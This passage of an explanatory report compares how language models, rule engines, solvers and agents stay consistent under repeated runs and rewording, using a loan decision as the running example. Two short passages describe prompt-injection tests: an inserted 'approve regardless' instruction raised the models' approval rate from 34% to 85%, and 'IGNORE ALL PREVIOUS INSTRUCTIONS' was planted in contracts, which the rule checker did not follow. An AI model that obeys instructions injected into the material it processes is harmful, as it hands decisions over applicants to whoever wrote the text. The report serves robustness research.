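Every model performed worse when individual words were damaged, including the two commercial models. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models or longer reasoning might do better. Paraphrasing the questions had little negative effect on most models, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that its standardised wording may have made the questions easier.

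Combining changes lowered accuracy much more than making one change at a time. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell by as much as 45%, and the size of the fall depended on which change came first. A real letter can easily contain typing errors, odd spacing and an irrelevant story, so tests of one change at a time may underestimate the problem.

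The paper also divides the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not. The variance of *Y* over all questions and variants is the sum of

- the variance between questions, which is high if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard
- the average variance within a question, which is high if the same question is right in one variant and wrong in another.

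The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. A model that is right 90% of the time has a brittleness of zero if it fails the same 10% of questions in every variant, and 100% if it fails every question in one variant out of ten.

The score was around 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial models. These scores are shares of the variance. For a model with 80% accuracy, a score of 50% means that about 16% of pairs of variants differ in whether the answer is right. For a model with 90% accuracy and a score of 25%, about 4.5% of pairs differ.

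Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so run-to-run noise counts as brittleness in their score. A model whose answers did not depend on the wording, but which answered every question correctly with probability 0.9, would also score 100%. They acknowledge this and call their estimate an upper bound.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether rewording changes the ranking of models, which matters to a lender choosing between them, but they measure changes in ranking differently. Brittlebench counts even one swap between neighbours as a changed order, and found that a single type of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues used rank correlation and found the MMLU ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98 for synonyms. Among 23 models, that still allows two or three of the 253 pairs to change places. On SQuAD and AMEGA,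 changes in syntax lowered the correlation to 0.87, or about 16 swapped pairs.

The largest of these studies, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), looked at open-ended tasks. It started with 12,000 instructions, for example to write code or solve a puzzle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced ten variants of each, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered each prompt, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

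Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller standard deviation across their eleven versions, and a linear fit explained 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and infer that good prompts are inherently robust. Some of the relationship may be arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 10, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 83 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 23.

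Other features of the design add to the measured variation. Two of the ten variants deliberately make the task vaguer, with words such as "roughly" and "if applicable", so a different answer may be appropriate. Each prompt received only one answer, so the scores also include the model's random variation. The judge scored all eleven answers together and was told to use the entire scale and avoid clustering, which would tend to spread out the scores of nearly equal answers. The study is better evidence of which prompts produce more varied answers than of how much wording matters.

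### Hardship stories that barely change the decision

Chun and Elkins ran a test closer to the lender's problem and found almost no effect. Their 162 prompts come from nine cases, three each in lending, medical triage and university grade appeals. Each case has 18 versions, combining three levels of emotional intensity, two writing styles and three conditions (an emotional story, a neutral passage of similar length, or a changed fact). They ran the story and neutral versions 20 times each on eight models at temperature 0.7 and got 14,618 usable replies.

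The neutral passages matter because a story also makes the prompt longer. Without them, the researchers couldn't have told whether a changed decision came from the emotional content or the extra text.

The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the stories than with the neutral passages, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories did not have larger effects. The paper expresses the result as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

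*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂)

Cohen's *h* was 0.003, which Chun and Elkins compare with values of 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of how framing affects people. From an approval rate of 34%, an *h* of 0.003 is a change of about 0.14 percentage points, while 0.3 would raise the rate to about 49% and 0.8 to about 73%. However, the human figures come from other experiments, and no people decided these nine cases.

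The paired flip rate was 2.9%, or 194 of 6,734 pairs. About 45% of the flips went from denial to approval and 55% the other way, which the researchers take as a sign of leftover randomness. A near-even split could also arise if stories helped some applicants and hurt others, but this is less likely because none of the nine cases showed a clear shift when analyzed separately. Comparing the existing 20 runs of each prompt with one another would test this directly.

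The result was similar when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore the story and labelled the story "applicant statement". Approvals rose by 1.0 point (interval −2.5 to +4.6). In the hardest version, which also dropped the rule against hardship stories and placed the story among the facts, approvals rose by 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8). Neither increase is distinguishable from zero, but both intervals extend beyond 3 points, Chun and Elkins's limit for a negligible effect. The evidence for "no effect" is therefore weaker in the conditions that most resemble an ordinary loan file.

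In a smaller trial, another model wrote stories designed to be as persuasive as possible. The drift was only 0.6 points, but the paper reports a flip rate of 43%. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision, so pairing answers from unrelated cases at random would produce a flip rate of about 44% (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). The answers in this trial may not have been paired case by case. If so, the 43% figure does not measure the stories' effect.

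The same models were much less stable when the added text was an instruction. Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless at the start of the prompt, before the description of the model's role, and the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%. Seven of the eight models largely followed the instruction, and two of them, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, approved every case. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected. The models' stability when stories were added is therefore not a general resistance to added text. The test doesn't show that an applicant could get the same result by writing "approve regardless" in a letter, because the start of the prompt is normally where an operator's own instructions go.

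### One model tested with two instruments

A model's apparent stability can also depend on how its inputs are reworded. In *Not Self-Decidable*, four models sorted conditions by whether an automated check could settle them. The experiment reworded each condition in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote paraphrases, and a second check tested whether the meaning was the same. The second placed the condition inside fixed, neutral templates without using a language model.

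The flip rate here is the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label when the wording changed. Conditions are contested if the four models originally disagreed on them, and clear if all four agreed.

| Model | Paraphrase, contested | Paraphrase, clear | Template, contested | Template, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |

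GPT-4o would have seemed fairly stable if tested only with paraphrases, because the difference between 15% and 8% could be due to chance. But the templates disrupted its tendency to give nearly every condition the same label. Claude Sonnet was significantly unstable under paraphrase but changed little under the templates. Llama 3.1 70B changed little under either.

Run-to-run noise probably accounts for only a small part of these figures. When the original test was repeated months later, GPT-4o gave the same label 97.2% of the time and Claude Opus 99.0%. This baseline is imperfect because comparing several wordings creates more opportunities for noise to produce a contradiction. A strict control would repeat the original wording as many times as there are variants.

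Another experiment changed the instructions instead of the conditions. Instructions with a decision procedure and eight worked examples made the models agree more often on regulatory text. Replacing the examples with eight others that were equally correct changed about a third of the conditions on which the models newly agreed. This new agreement was 58% accurate with one set of examples and 76% accurate with the other. A lender who tests only rewordings of applicants' files would miss this effect, even though one edit to the lender's prompt could change many decisions at once.

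### What reconciles stability with brittleness

Brittlebench's typing errors and spacing changes alter the tokens of the question, which the model has to interpret before it can answer. The hardship study leaves the facts and rules intact and adds a story. Chun and Elkins explicitly distinguish their subject from sensitivity to format and order, which they didn't test. Brittlebench's results offer some support for the distinction. Added text lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the three Qwen models by less than 2 points each, compared with 6 to 9 points for word-level changes. But it lowered the weakest Llama model's score by 15 points, so the difference does not hold for every model.

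The cases also differ in how close the decision is. As with rounding noise, a shift in the logits matters most when the options are nearly tied. At temperature 1, a change in wording that lowers DENY's logit lead over APPROVE by 1 cuts the probability of denial from 62% to 38% if the lead was 0.5, but only from 99.8% to 99.3% if it was 6. Chun and Elkins chose cases that the stated rules settle, most of them by a simple threshold. A small shift can matter much more on exam questions where a model is unsure.

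The results for contested and clear conditions in *Not Self-Decidable* fit this explanation well. Under the same templates, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 44% of the contested conditions and 7% of the clear ones. Chun and Elkins's additional tests support it less firmly. Of their three cases without a clear right answer, one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress" shifted by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. In five immigration cases, the average shift was 0.8 points, small but statistically detectable, and Llama 3 8B shifted by 6.1 points. The explanation is still an inference because it rests on how clear the cases look, not on measured logits.

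The studies' different scores also widen the apparent gap. Chun and Elkins report an average shift, which would make any model look steadier because opposite changes cancel. Romanou and colleagues report the drop to the worst variant in each group.

The two results are therefore compatible, but a lender can't use one in place of the other. Evidence that a model ignores hardship stories in clear cases doesn't show that it will handle a badly scanned form, or an applicant whose documents don't clearly support either decision. A useful test would apply typing errors, spacing changes and hardship stories to the same files, including close cases, and report the same measures for each type of change.

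### Reducing sensitivity through prompts and training

The easiest remedy is a more specific prompt. Xie and colleagues built a system that rewrites instructions to include technical terms and explicit steps, then tested it on 2,000 samples in each of six areas. For code, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell by 40%, and the average rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell by 53%, but the average also fell, from 79 to 73. Scores for medical answers varied less, but their average fell slightly. One rewritten prompt turned a request to sort a list into a request for a particular sorting method, so some of the gain in consistency comes from narrowing the task. This is probably an advantage for loan decisions, where the lender wants one fixed rule.

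Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with three damaging word-level changes. Letting the model reason before it answered made it more accurate overall, but reduced the accuracy lost to these changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Some methods train the model to be less sensitive to wording. The simplest uses several phrasings of each instruction instead of one. Others penalize the model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings, or push its internal representations of equivalent phrasings closer together. Sadrieh compared examples of all three with a new method that changes how the training step combines the phrasings.

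Each training step computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every weight in the model. Different phrasings of the same example can produce opposite adjustments. Suppose three phrasings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1 to one weight. The average is 1.33, because the third partly cancels the other two. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction most phrasings share, and averages only the adjustments in that direction, which gives 2.5 here if none are small enough to discard. A second method, Prompt-DARE, discards adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, then resolves conflicts in the same way.

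At least two phrasings disagreed about the direction for 57% of the weights, and ordinary averaging shrank the gradient by about a fifth. When training updated all of a model's weights, the new methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, halving this variance also halves the share of phrasing pairs with different scores. The older methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance, and the benefits of the two that add a penalty or align representations did not carry over to test data that differed from the training data.

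These results come from one thesis on four models, and about half the variance remained. A lender that trains a model this way would still have to test it on loan files, preferably with types of rewording that the training did not include.

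## Rule engines, solvers and hybrid pipelines

Better prompts and training reduce a language model's sensitivity to wording but don't eliminate it. The lender can avoid the problem by having code compare the score with 680. The code normally gives the same decision on every run, but some common programming choices make the decision vary. Rules that search text or depend on a logic solver can also give a different result after a harmless edit.

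### How code stops being deterministic

The coded loan rule can give different results for the same file only if the program also depends on something outside the file. *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026) lists what must stay fixed for a rule-based document checker to be deterministic: the document, the rules and their order, the configuration and the software version. Anything the programmer leaves off such a list can make the results vary. The table gives some common examples for the loan rule.

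| Source of variation | How it could affect the loan | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered collections | The program keeps reports from three credit bureaus in no fixed order and uses whichever comes out first. | Sort the reports |
| Concurrency | The program contacts all three bureaus at once and uses the first reply. | Wait for all the replies, then choose by a fixed rule |
| Clocks | A rule about missed payments in the last 24 months depends on today's date. | Store the date as part of the input |
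| Time limits | The program refers a file to a person if a calculation takes over two seconds, which happens more often on a busy machine. | Limit the number of steps instead |
| Random seeds | A solver uses random numbers to guide its search. | Store the seed |
| Library updates | A new version rounds a debt ratio of 40.04% to 40.0%, which is within the limit. | Keep the old version, or retest before updating |

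Unordered collections are an easily overlooked source of nondeterminism. In Python, the order of text items in a set can change each time the program starts. If the bureaus report scores of 672, 684 and 691, a program that uses the first item in such a set will deny the applicant after some restarts and approve them after others. Rerunning the rule 1,000 times without restarting the program would probably not reveal this.

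Running tasks in parallel does not affect determinism if the tasks share nothing. Guntupalli ran up to 256 copies of the document checker at once, each with its own memory, on the same document, and every copy produced the same output.

### Edits that a pattern misses

Apart from the unavoidable edge at every cut-off, a deterministic rule can also be unstable because it searches text.

Guntupalli's checker flags risky clauses in contracts using 25 rules written as regular expressions, which match particular sequences of characters. A simple pattern for "attorneys' fees" would find "the losing party shall pay attorneys' fees" but not "the losing party shall bear all legal costs". It could also miss the first phrase if a word processor had replaced the straight apostrophe with a curly one.

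On 85 synthetic contracts with known answers, the checker raised 14 false alarms and missed five clauses it should have flagged. Guntupalli attributes the misses to wording the rules didn't cover. In two employment agreements, for example, the rule for attorneys' fees found no match. One false alarm came from a clause that capped a company's liability but made an "unlimited" exception. The checker flagged the clause as an unlimited promise to cover the other side's losses.

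These counts are hard to turn into an error rate because the paper doesn't state how many risky clauses the contracts contained. The synthetic contracts also have planned variations in wording, so the checker might miss more clauses in contracts written by many different lawyers. Running the checker again would repeat all 19 errors.

The same literal matching protects the checker from instructions hidden in a document. Guntupalli inserted text such as "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" into four documents, and the checker still reported the original findings in all 16 tests. By contrast, an inserted instruction more than doubled the approval rate of the language models in Chun and Elkins's study.

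### Solvers that fail after renaming or reordering

When rules interact in complicated ways, programmers may use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical statements true. The lender could use one to check whether its full rule book would ever approve an applicant with a score below 680. The solver returns "sat" if it finds such an applicant and "unsat" if it proves that none exists. It may also return "unknown" or run out of time, because some of these problems are extremely hard and others have no general method for solving them.

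Renaming a variable from "score" to "fico", or reordering the rules, does not affect the logic. But solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, and names and order can influence those choices. After such an edit, a solver that had quickly found a proof can therefore return "unknown" or time out.

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in 17,043 queries from six projects in which programmers had used a solver to prove software correct. For each query, it tested 60 variants with shuffled statements, 60 with renamed symbols and 60 with different random seeds for the solver, allowing the solver a minute per variant. It classified a query as stable if the solver proved at least 95% of the variants, unsolvable if the solver proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. It also classified a query as unstable if the three types of change led to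 different classifications.

With the newest version of Z3, a widely used Microsoft solver, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. In that project, more than a third of the unstable queries showed up only when the researchers shuffled the statements, and 3.9% only when they changed the seed. Reseeding alone, which some verification tools offered as a check, would have missed many of them. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds had little effect on the share of unstable queries.

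Updating the Z3 solver from one version to another also made 285 stable queries unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced two-thirds of these to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. One of these changes added eight lines of code and deleted two. Z3's developers had independently identified the same two changes and have since released a fix.

Instability varies widely across other projects and solvers. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the Mariposa test to projects written in Verus, a newer verification language. In one project, 0 to 0.3% of queries were unstable, depending on how many background facts each query included, and in another the share reached 1.4%. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested the solvers Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 shuffled queries, with a 20-minute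 limit for each. They called a query unstable if the solver finished on some orderings but not others, or if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their mean. The table gives the share of unstable queries. Hard queries are those that had timed out on at least one solver.

| Source of the queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
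| Checking that a program can't reach an error state | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Solver competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| Working out what a program can do, path by path | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |

Harder queries were usually less stable. Some queries took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

### Why the order matters, and whether it has to

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain one cause with a small puzzle, slightly simplified here. Let *f* be an unknown function about which the solver has four statements:

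- *f*(0) is greater than 0.
- *f*(3) is less than 0.
- Rule A: *f*(*x* + 1) is greater than *f*(*x*) for every *x*.
- Rule B: *f*(*x* + 2) is greater than *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

Using rule A three times shows that *f*(3) is greater than *f*(0) and therefore positive. This contradicts the second statement, so the solver should return "unsat".

A solver could apply such rules forever, so it gives each new expression a depth and stops at a limit, here 3. Rule A adds 1 to the depth, while rule B adds 3 because its full version creates more new expressions. If the solver reaches *f*(2) by applying rule A twice, the depth is 2, and one more use of rule A completes the proof at depth 3. But if it reaches *f*(2) through rule B first, it records a depth of 3. The next step would exceed the limit, so the solver stops and returns "unknown", even though the statements are the same.

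Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep track of the shallowest route to each expression. This removed 94% of the switches between "unsat" and "unknown" in the most persistently unstable part of the Mariposa collection. Timeouts fell by only 2%. Z3 includes the new method from version 5.0.

The improvement supports an earlier argument by the same researchers that most of the instability users encounter comes from fixable engineering faults rather than the inherent difficulty of the problems. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) examined 11 unstable queries by hand. Six were due to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings and three to users' mistaken expectations about a documented feature. One query quickly returned either "unsat" or "unknown" depending on the seed, and raising a single limit stabilised it. However, the sample was small, and the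 researchers picked queries they had come across or that users had reported.

In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of 615 unstable queries to find the statements that caused the instability. In 61% of the queries, the cause was a single statement among thousands. Their tool repaired 70% of all the queries. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attributes 78% of instability to statements irrelevant to the proof.

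Converting every query to standard names and a standard order has worked less well. *Cazamariposas* reports that one such method reduced instability by 20% in one project but increased it by 76% in another and by 4% overall.

These studies test proofs about software, which often involve thousands of general statements, not decisions about individual applicants. For one applicant with a known score, income and debt ratio, a solver has only a few comparisons to check, so this kind of failure seems unlikely. The risk is greater when the lender asks about all possible applicants, or encodes a long statute whose rules refer to one another. If the surrounding program denies applicants when the solver returns "unknown", reordering the rule book could turn an approval into a denial. Referring such cases to a person would avoid this.

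### Rules that decide and a model that explains

In Guntupalli's pipeline, a language model writes readable explanations of the contract checker's findings but does not influence them. The model runs after the rules finish and receives a copy of the findings without the contract.

Guntupalli's study used 115 documents and tested repeatability by running 15 of them 20 times each. The rules produced the same findings for a given document every time, across all 300 runs. A language model that analysed the contracts directly produced an average of 18.3 distinct sets of outputs per document in 20 runs, and no document got the same output every time.

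The rules' perfect score confirms that the software works as designed, since matching fixed patterns against fixed text should always give the same result. The language model's score is harder to interpret because the test compared whole free-form answers, so a reworded finding could count as a difference. As in the earlier studies where models reworded the same answer, many of the 18.3 versions may have flagged the same clauses. The overall risk rating is the closest thing in this study to a decision, but Guntupalli doesn't report how often the model's rating changed.

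In a second comparison, the model had to answer in a fixed data format. The three runs all gave different outputs for each of the six documents. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, and the test again compared complete outputs. The result shows that a fixed format doesn't remove sampling noise, but not how much the findings would vary at temperature zero or on a server with batch-invariant software.

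The study also can't show which system is better at finding risky clauses, because it reports false alarms and misses for the rules but not for the language model. The model made an average of 0.43 claims per document that the text didn't support, but it might still have recognised the attorneys' fees clauses that the patterns missed.

The explanations varied even though the findings did not. Guntupalli requested explanations for four documents twice at temperature zero and twice at 1.0, and the two versions differed every time. This is harmless for the lender as long as staff act only on the coded decision. But if a loan officer uses the explanation to decide whether to override a denial, the variation can affect the decision.

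### A model that extracts facts and rules that decide

The contract checker's rules work directly on text, but the lender's rule needs a number, which a language model may have to extract from scanned papers. Any extraction error then changes the rule's input.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model processes the same file many times and extracts the correct score of 672 in 96% of runs, 762 in 3% and 627 in 1%. Two runs then disagree about the score 7.7% of the time. The code denies the loan at both 672 and 627, so the decision differs less often:

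Flip rate between pairs = 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%

The rule's decision therefore doesn't change when an error leaves the score on the same side of the cut-off. For an applicant with a score of 679, however, an error of one point is enough to get the loan approved. Rerunning the model would not reveal the error if it extracts 762 every time.

The model's sensitivity to wording also affects the decision through the facts it extracts. If a rewritten letter leads the model to record take-home pay as income before tax, the code will correctly compute a debt ratio from the wrong income. To test this design, the lender should compare the extracted facts as well as the decisions, between runs and between versions of a file.

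Automatic checks can catch some errors in a language model's output. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a system for writing software in which a deterministic check, called a guard, accepts or rejects each piece of the model's output. After a rejection, the program adds the reason to the prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Thompson tested the system on three programming tasks with 13 small models. Among the models that could follow instructions reliably, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, with 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation.

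A guard for the loan could reject any score outside the FICO range of 300 to 850. It would reject a score of 6,720 but accept a co-signer's score of 762. Guards also don't make the output deterministic, since two different answers can both pass.

### A small trained model in place of the rules

If nobody can write good rules, a small trained model can make the decision after the extraction step. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, describes such a pipeline for advising university students. A language model is meant to convert each student's records into 12 numbers, such as marks, online activity and late submissions. A second model, with about 624,000 parameters, then chooses one of five actions, for example arranging a call with a tutor, sending a reminder or doing nothing. It has thousands of times fewer parameters than a typical language model. Atkinson trains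 it once on past students and exports it as a fixed file. The model scores each action and always picks the one with the highest score.

Atkinson used records of 800 students to compare this model with three systems in which GPT-4o chose the action. Each system processed the same student at the same point in the course ten times. The flip rate is the share of repeats in which the action differed from the first run. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures.

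| System | Temperature | Flip rate in the repeatability results | Flip rate in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a search over student summaries | 0.7 | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with access to a database | 0.1 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o with the 12 numbers | 0.1 | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Small decision model | None | 0% | 0% |

The larger figures might count every case in which the action changed at least once, but that can't explain the third row, because if only 0.2% of repeats differ, at most about 2% of cases can contain a change. The results show that GPT-4o sometimes changed its action, but not how often. None of the GPT-4o systems ran at temperature zero, so deliberate sampling contributed to their variation.

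The small model's 0% is more reliable because it follows from the design. Atkinson calls it a mathematical guarantee, which is reasonable for one file of weights on one set-up. On another type of processor, rounding could change the action if the top two scores were almost equal. The result does not depend on this type of model, since a standard decision-tree classifier that Atkinson trained on the same data also had a flip rate of 0%.

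The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole pipeline, because Atkinson didn't test the extraction step. The test took the 12 numbers from a clean database with ordinary code, to measure the decision step alone. In real use, a language model might extract 14 late days on one run and 15 on the next, which could change the action. The paper reports no flip rate for this, and it doesn't test how small changes to the 12 numbers affect the decision. The lender can read the cut-off of 680 in its own code, but a trained model's boundaries are harder to find.

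Retraining can also change decisions. It takes less than four minutes on an ordinary processor, and Atkinson suggests that institutions could do it daily or hourly. A student with the same 12 numbers might then get a reminder on Monday and a call from a tutor on Tuesday. Each model would be deterministic, but reproducing Monday's decision would require the model file used that day.

In Atkinson's first version of the model, an export error saved untrained weights instead of the trained ones, a fault that a repeatability test could not have caught. Two weeks into the course, the model's action matched the reference policy, a fixed rule that Atkinson wrote to label the correct action, for only 8.6% of students. After Atkinson fixed the export and retrained the model, its action matched for 99.8% of a different group of students at the same point in the course.

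## Agents that act over many steps

Atkinson's pipeline chooses one action for a student and stops, whereas an agent takes a series of actions. A language model chooses an action, such as a database query or an email, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action until it finishes the task. Small differences can grow because each result becomes part of the next input. Two runs of the same task may involve quite different actions, though they can still reach the same outcome.

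### How runs drift apart

Suppose the lender has an agent that assembles loan files and recommends a decision. On one run, it requests the credit report first, finds the score of 672 and recommends denial. On another, it opens the bank statements first and spends ten steps tracing a large deposit before it requests the credit report and recommends denial. On a third, it also traces the deposit but recommends approval without ever requesting the credit report.

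After the first step, these runs are no longer repeats of the same request, because the model receives different input. *GraphACM* (2026) makes this point about repeated runs in general and proposes comparing actions only where two runs have reached the same state.

As with tokens, even a low chance of divergence at each step adds up. If each step has an independent 2% chance of departing from the usual path, about 33% of 20-step runs will depart from it at least once. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, and attributed this to their larger number of decision points. Two of the models it tested, Opus and Qwen, both had a best single-run score of 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce its score.

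The differences can also start outside the model. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that tools and surroundings can return different results, so runs can diverge even under deterministic decoding. For example, a web search may list different pages an hour later, which batch-invariant software can't prevent.

An agent's overall benchmark score varies too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) evaluated each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The share of tasks solved changed between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. According to the paper, an improvement of three percentage points measured on a single run could be due to chance alone.

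### Consistency of outcome, path and cost

Rabanser and colleagues measure three kinds of consistency, starting with whether the agent succeeds or fails each time. They run every task *K* times and calculate the share of successes, *p̂*. The score is the average over all tasks of

Outcome consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
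| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

For a task solved in four of five runs, *p̂* is 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice scores 0.04.

Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds or fails by coin flip should score 0, but five flips can't split evenly. They all match in 2 of the 32 possible sequences, split four to one in 10, and split three to two in 20. The average score is therefore

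(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

With 20 runs, the average would be 0.05. For five runs, readers can correct a published average *C* for this bias by calculating (5*C* − 1)/4, which turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.6 into 0.5. The corrected score equals 1 minus twice the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs in which one run succeeds and the other fails.

The formula ignores what the agent did when it failed. A decision to approve or deny a loan can be wrong in only one way, so two failures on the same application are the same decision. But on an open question, an agent that gives five different wrong answers still gets a perfect score of 1.

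The second kind of consistency is in the path an agent takes, which Rabanser and colleagues score in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The second compares the order of actions, using edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average difference.

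Suppose the loan agent's usual path is to fetch the credit report, fetch the tax forms, add up the debts and recommend a decision.

| Another run | Score for types of action | Score for order |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the tax forms before the credit report | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fetches the credit report twice in a row | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A count of unique sequences, a method that *GraphACM* criticises, would treat both runs simply as different from the usual one.

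Neither path score covers the details of an action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent uses from the arguments, which are the values it passes to each tool. The paper hypothesises that the sequence varies much less than the arguments. This distinction would matter to a lender because an agent can use the same sequence of tools to pay $1,000 or $10,000.

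The third kind of consistency is in resource use. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to outside services, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and convert the result *v* into a score of e^(−*v*). If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is 0.61. They count only successful runs, so that runs where the agent gives up early don't distort the score.

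Some tasks don't require an agent to follow the same path every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the path scores for creative work, or where exploring several routes helps an agent get around obstacles. The lender might accept any order of steps as long as every run includes the credit report.

### Success in every run

Two common benchmark scores also use repeated runs. One, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and the other, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds every time. If the chance of success on a task is *p* and the runs are independent:

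pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

Two hypothetical agents are both right 80% of the time. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
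| Outcome consistency, without the five-run bias | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B looks better if somebody checks the attempts and keeps a good one, as a programmer might. The lender acts on a single run and usually can't tell whether that run was good, so Agent A is easier to use safely. Staff can learn which kinds of file Agent A gets wrong and process those themselves.

### Three ratios for changed conditions

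Rabanser and colleagues also test what happens when conditions change. They divide the agent's accuracy under the new conditions by its original accuracy, and cap the result at 1:

Robustness = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

They calculate this ratio for faults, a changed environment and reworded instructions.

In the fault test, tools time out, return errors or lose their connection. The nominal fault rate is 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore receives a lasting failure on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

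The environment test changes the format of the data and the names of the tools' inputs, but not their meaning. For example, a departure time changes from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and its field name uses capital letters instead of underscores. The third test uses five versions of each task, reworded by GPT-4o to include the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of a hurried user.

A ratio of accuracies, like the drop in accuracy between two formats, misses changes that cancel out. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, rewording them could turn 20 successes into failures and all 20 failures into successes. Its robustness would still be a perfect 1, even though 40% of the results had changed.

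The cap hides improvements as well. If rewording raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the score is 1, although the agent is sensitive to wording. The cap also makes noise one-sided, since a lucky run can't raise the score above 1 but an unlucky one can lower it. Reporting the share of tasks that changed in each direction, next to the same figure for reruns with the original wording, would avoid both problems.

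### Results for fifteen models

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings, and an agent succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero for the models that allow it.

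Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over these two years, but reliability improved much less. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier to perform consistently because they allow fewer actions, but say that difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The last of these isn't a form of determinism or perturbation stability, so the separate results are more useful here:

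- Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest.
- Agents chose similar types of action on each run but varied the order.
- Costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.
- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats.
- Sensitivity to reworded instructions differed greatly between models, and was worse on GAIA.

The last two results may differ partly because the fault test was mild. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

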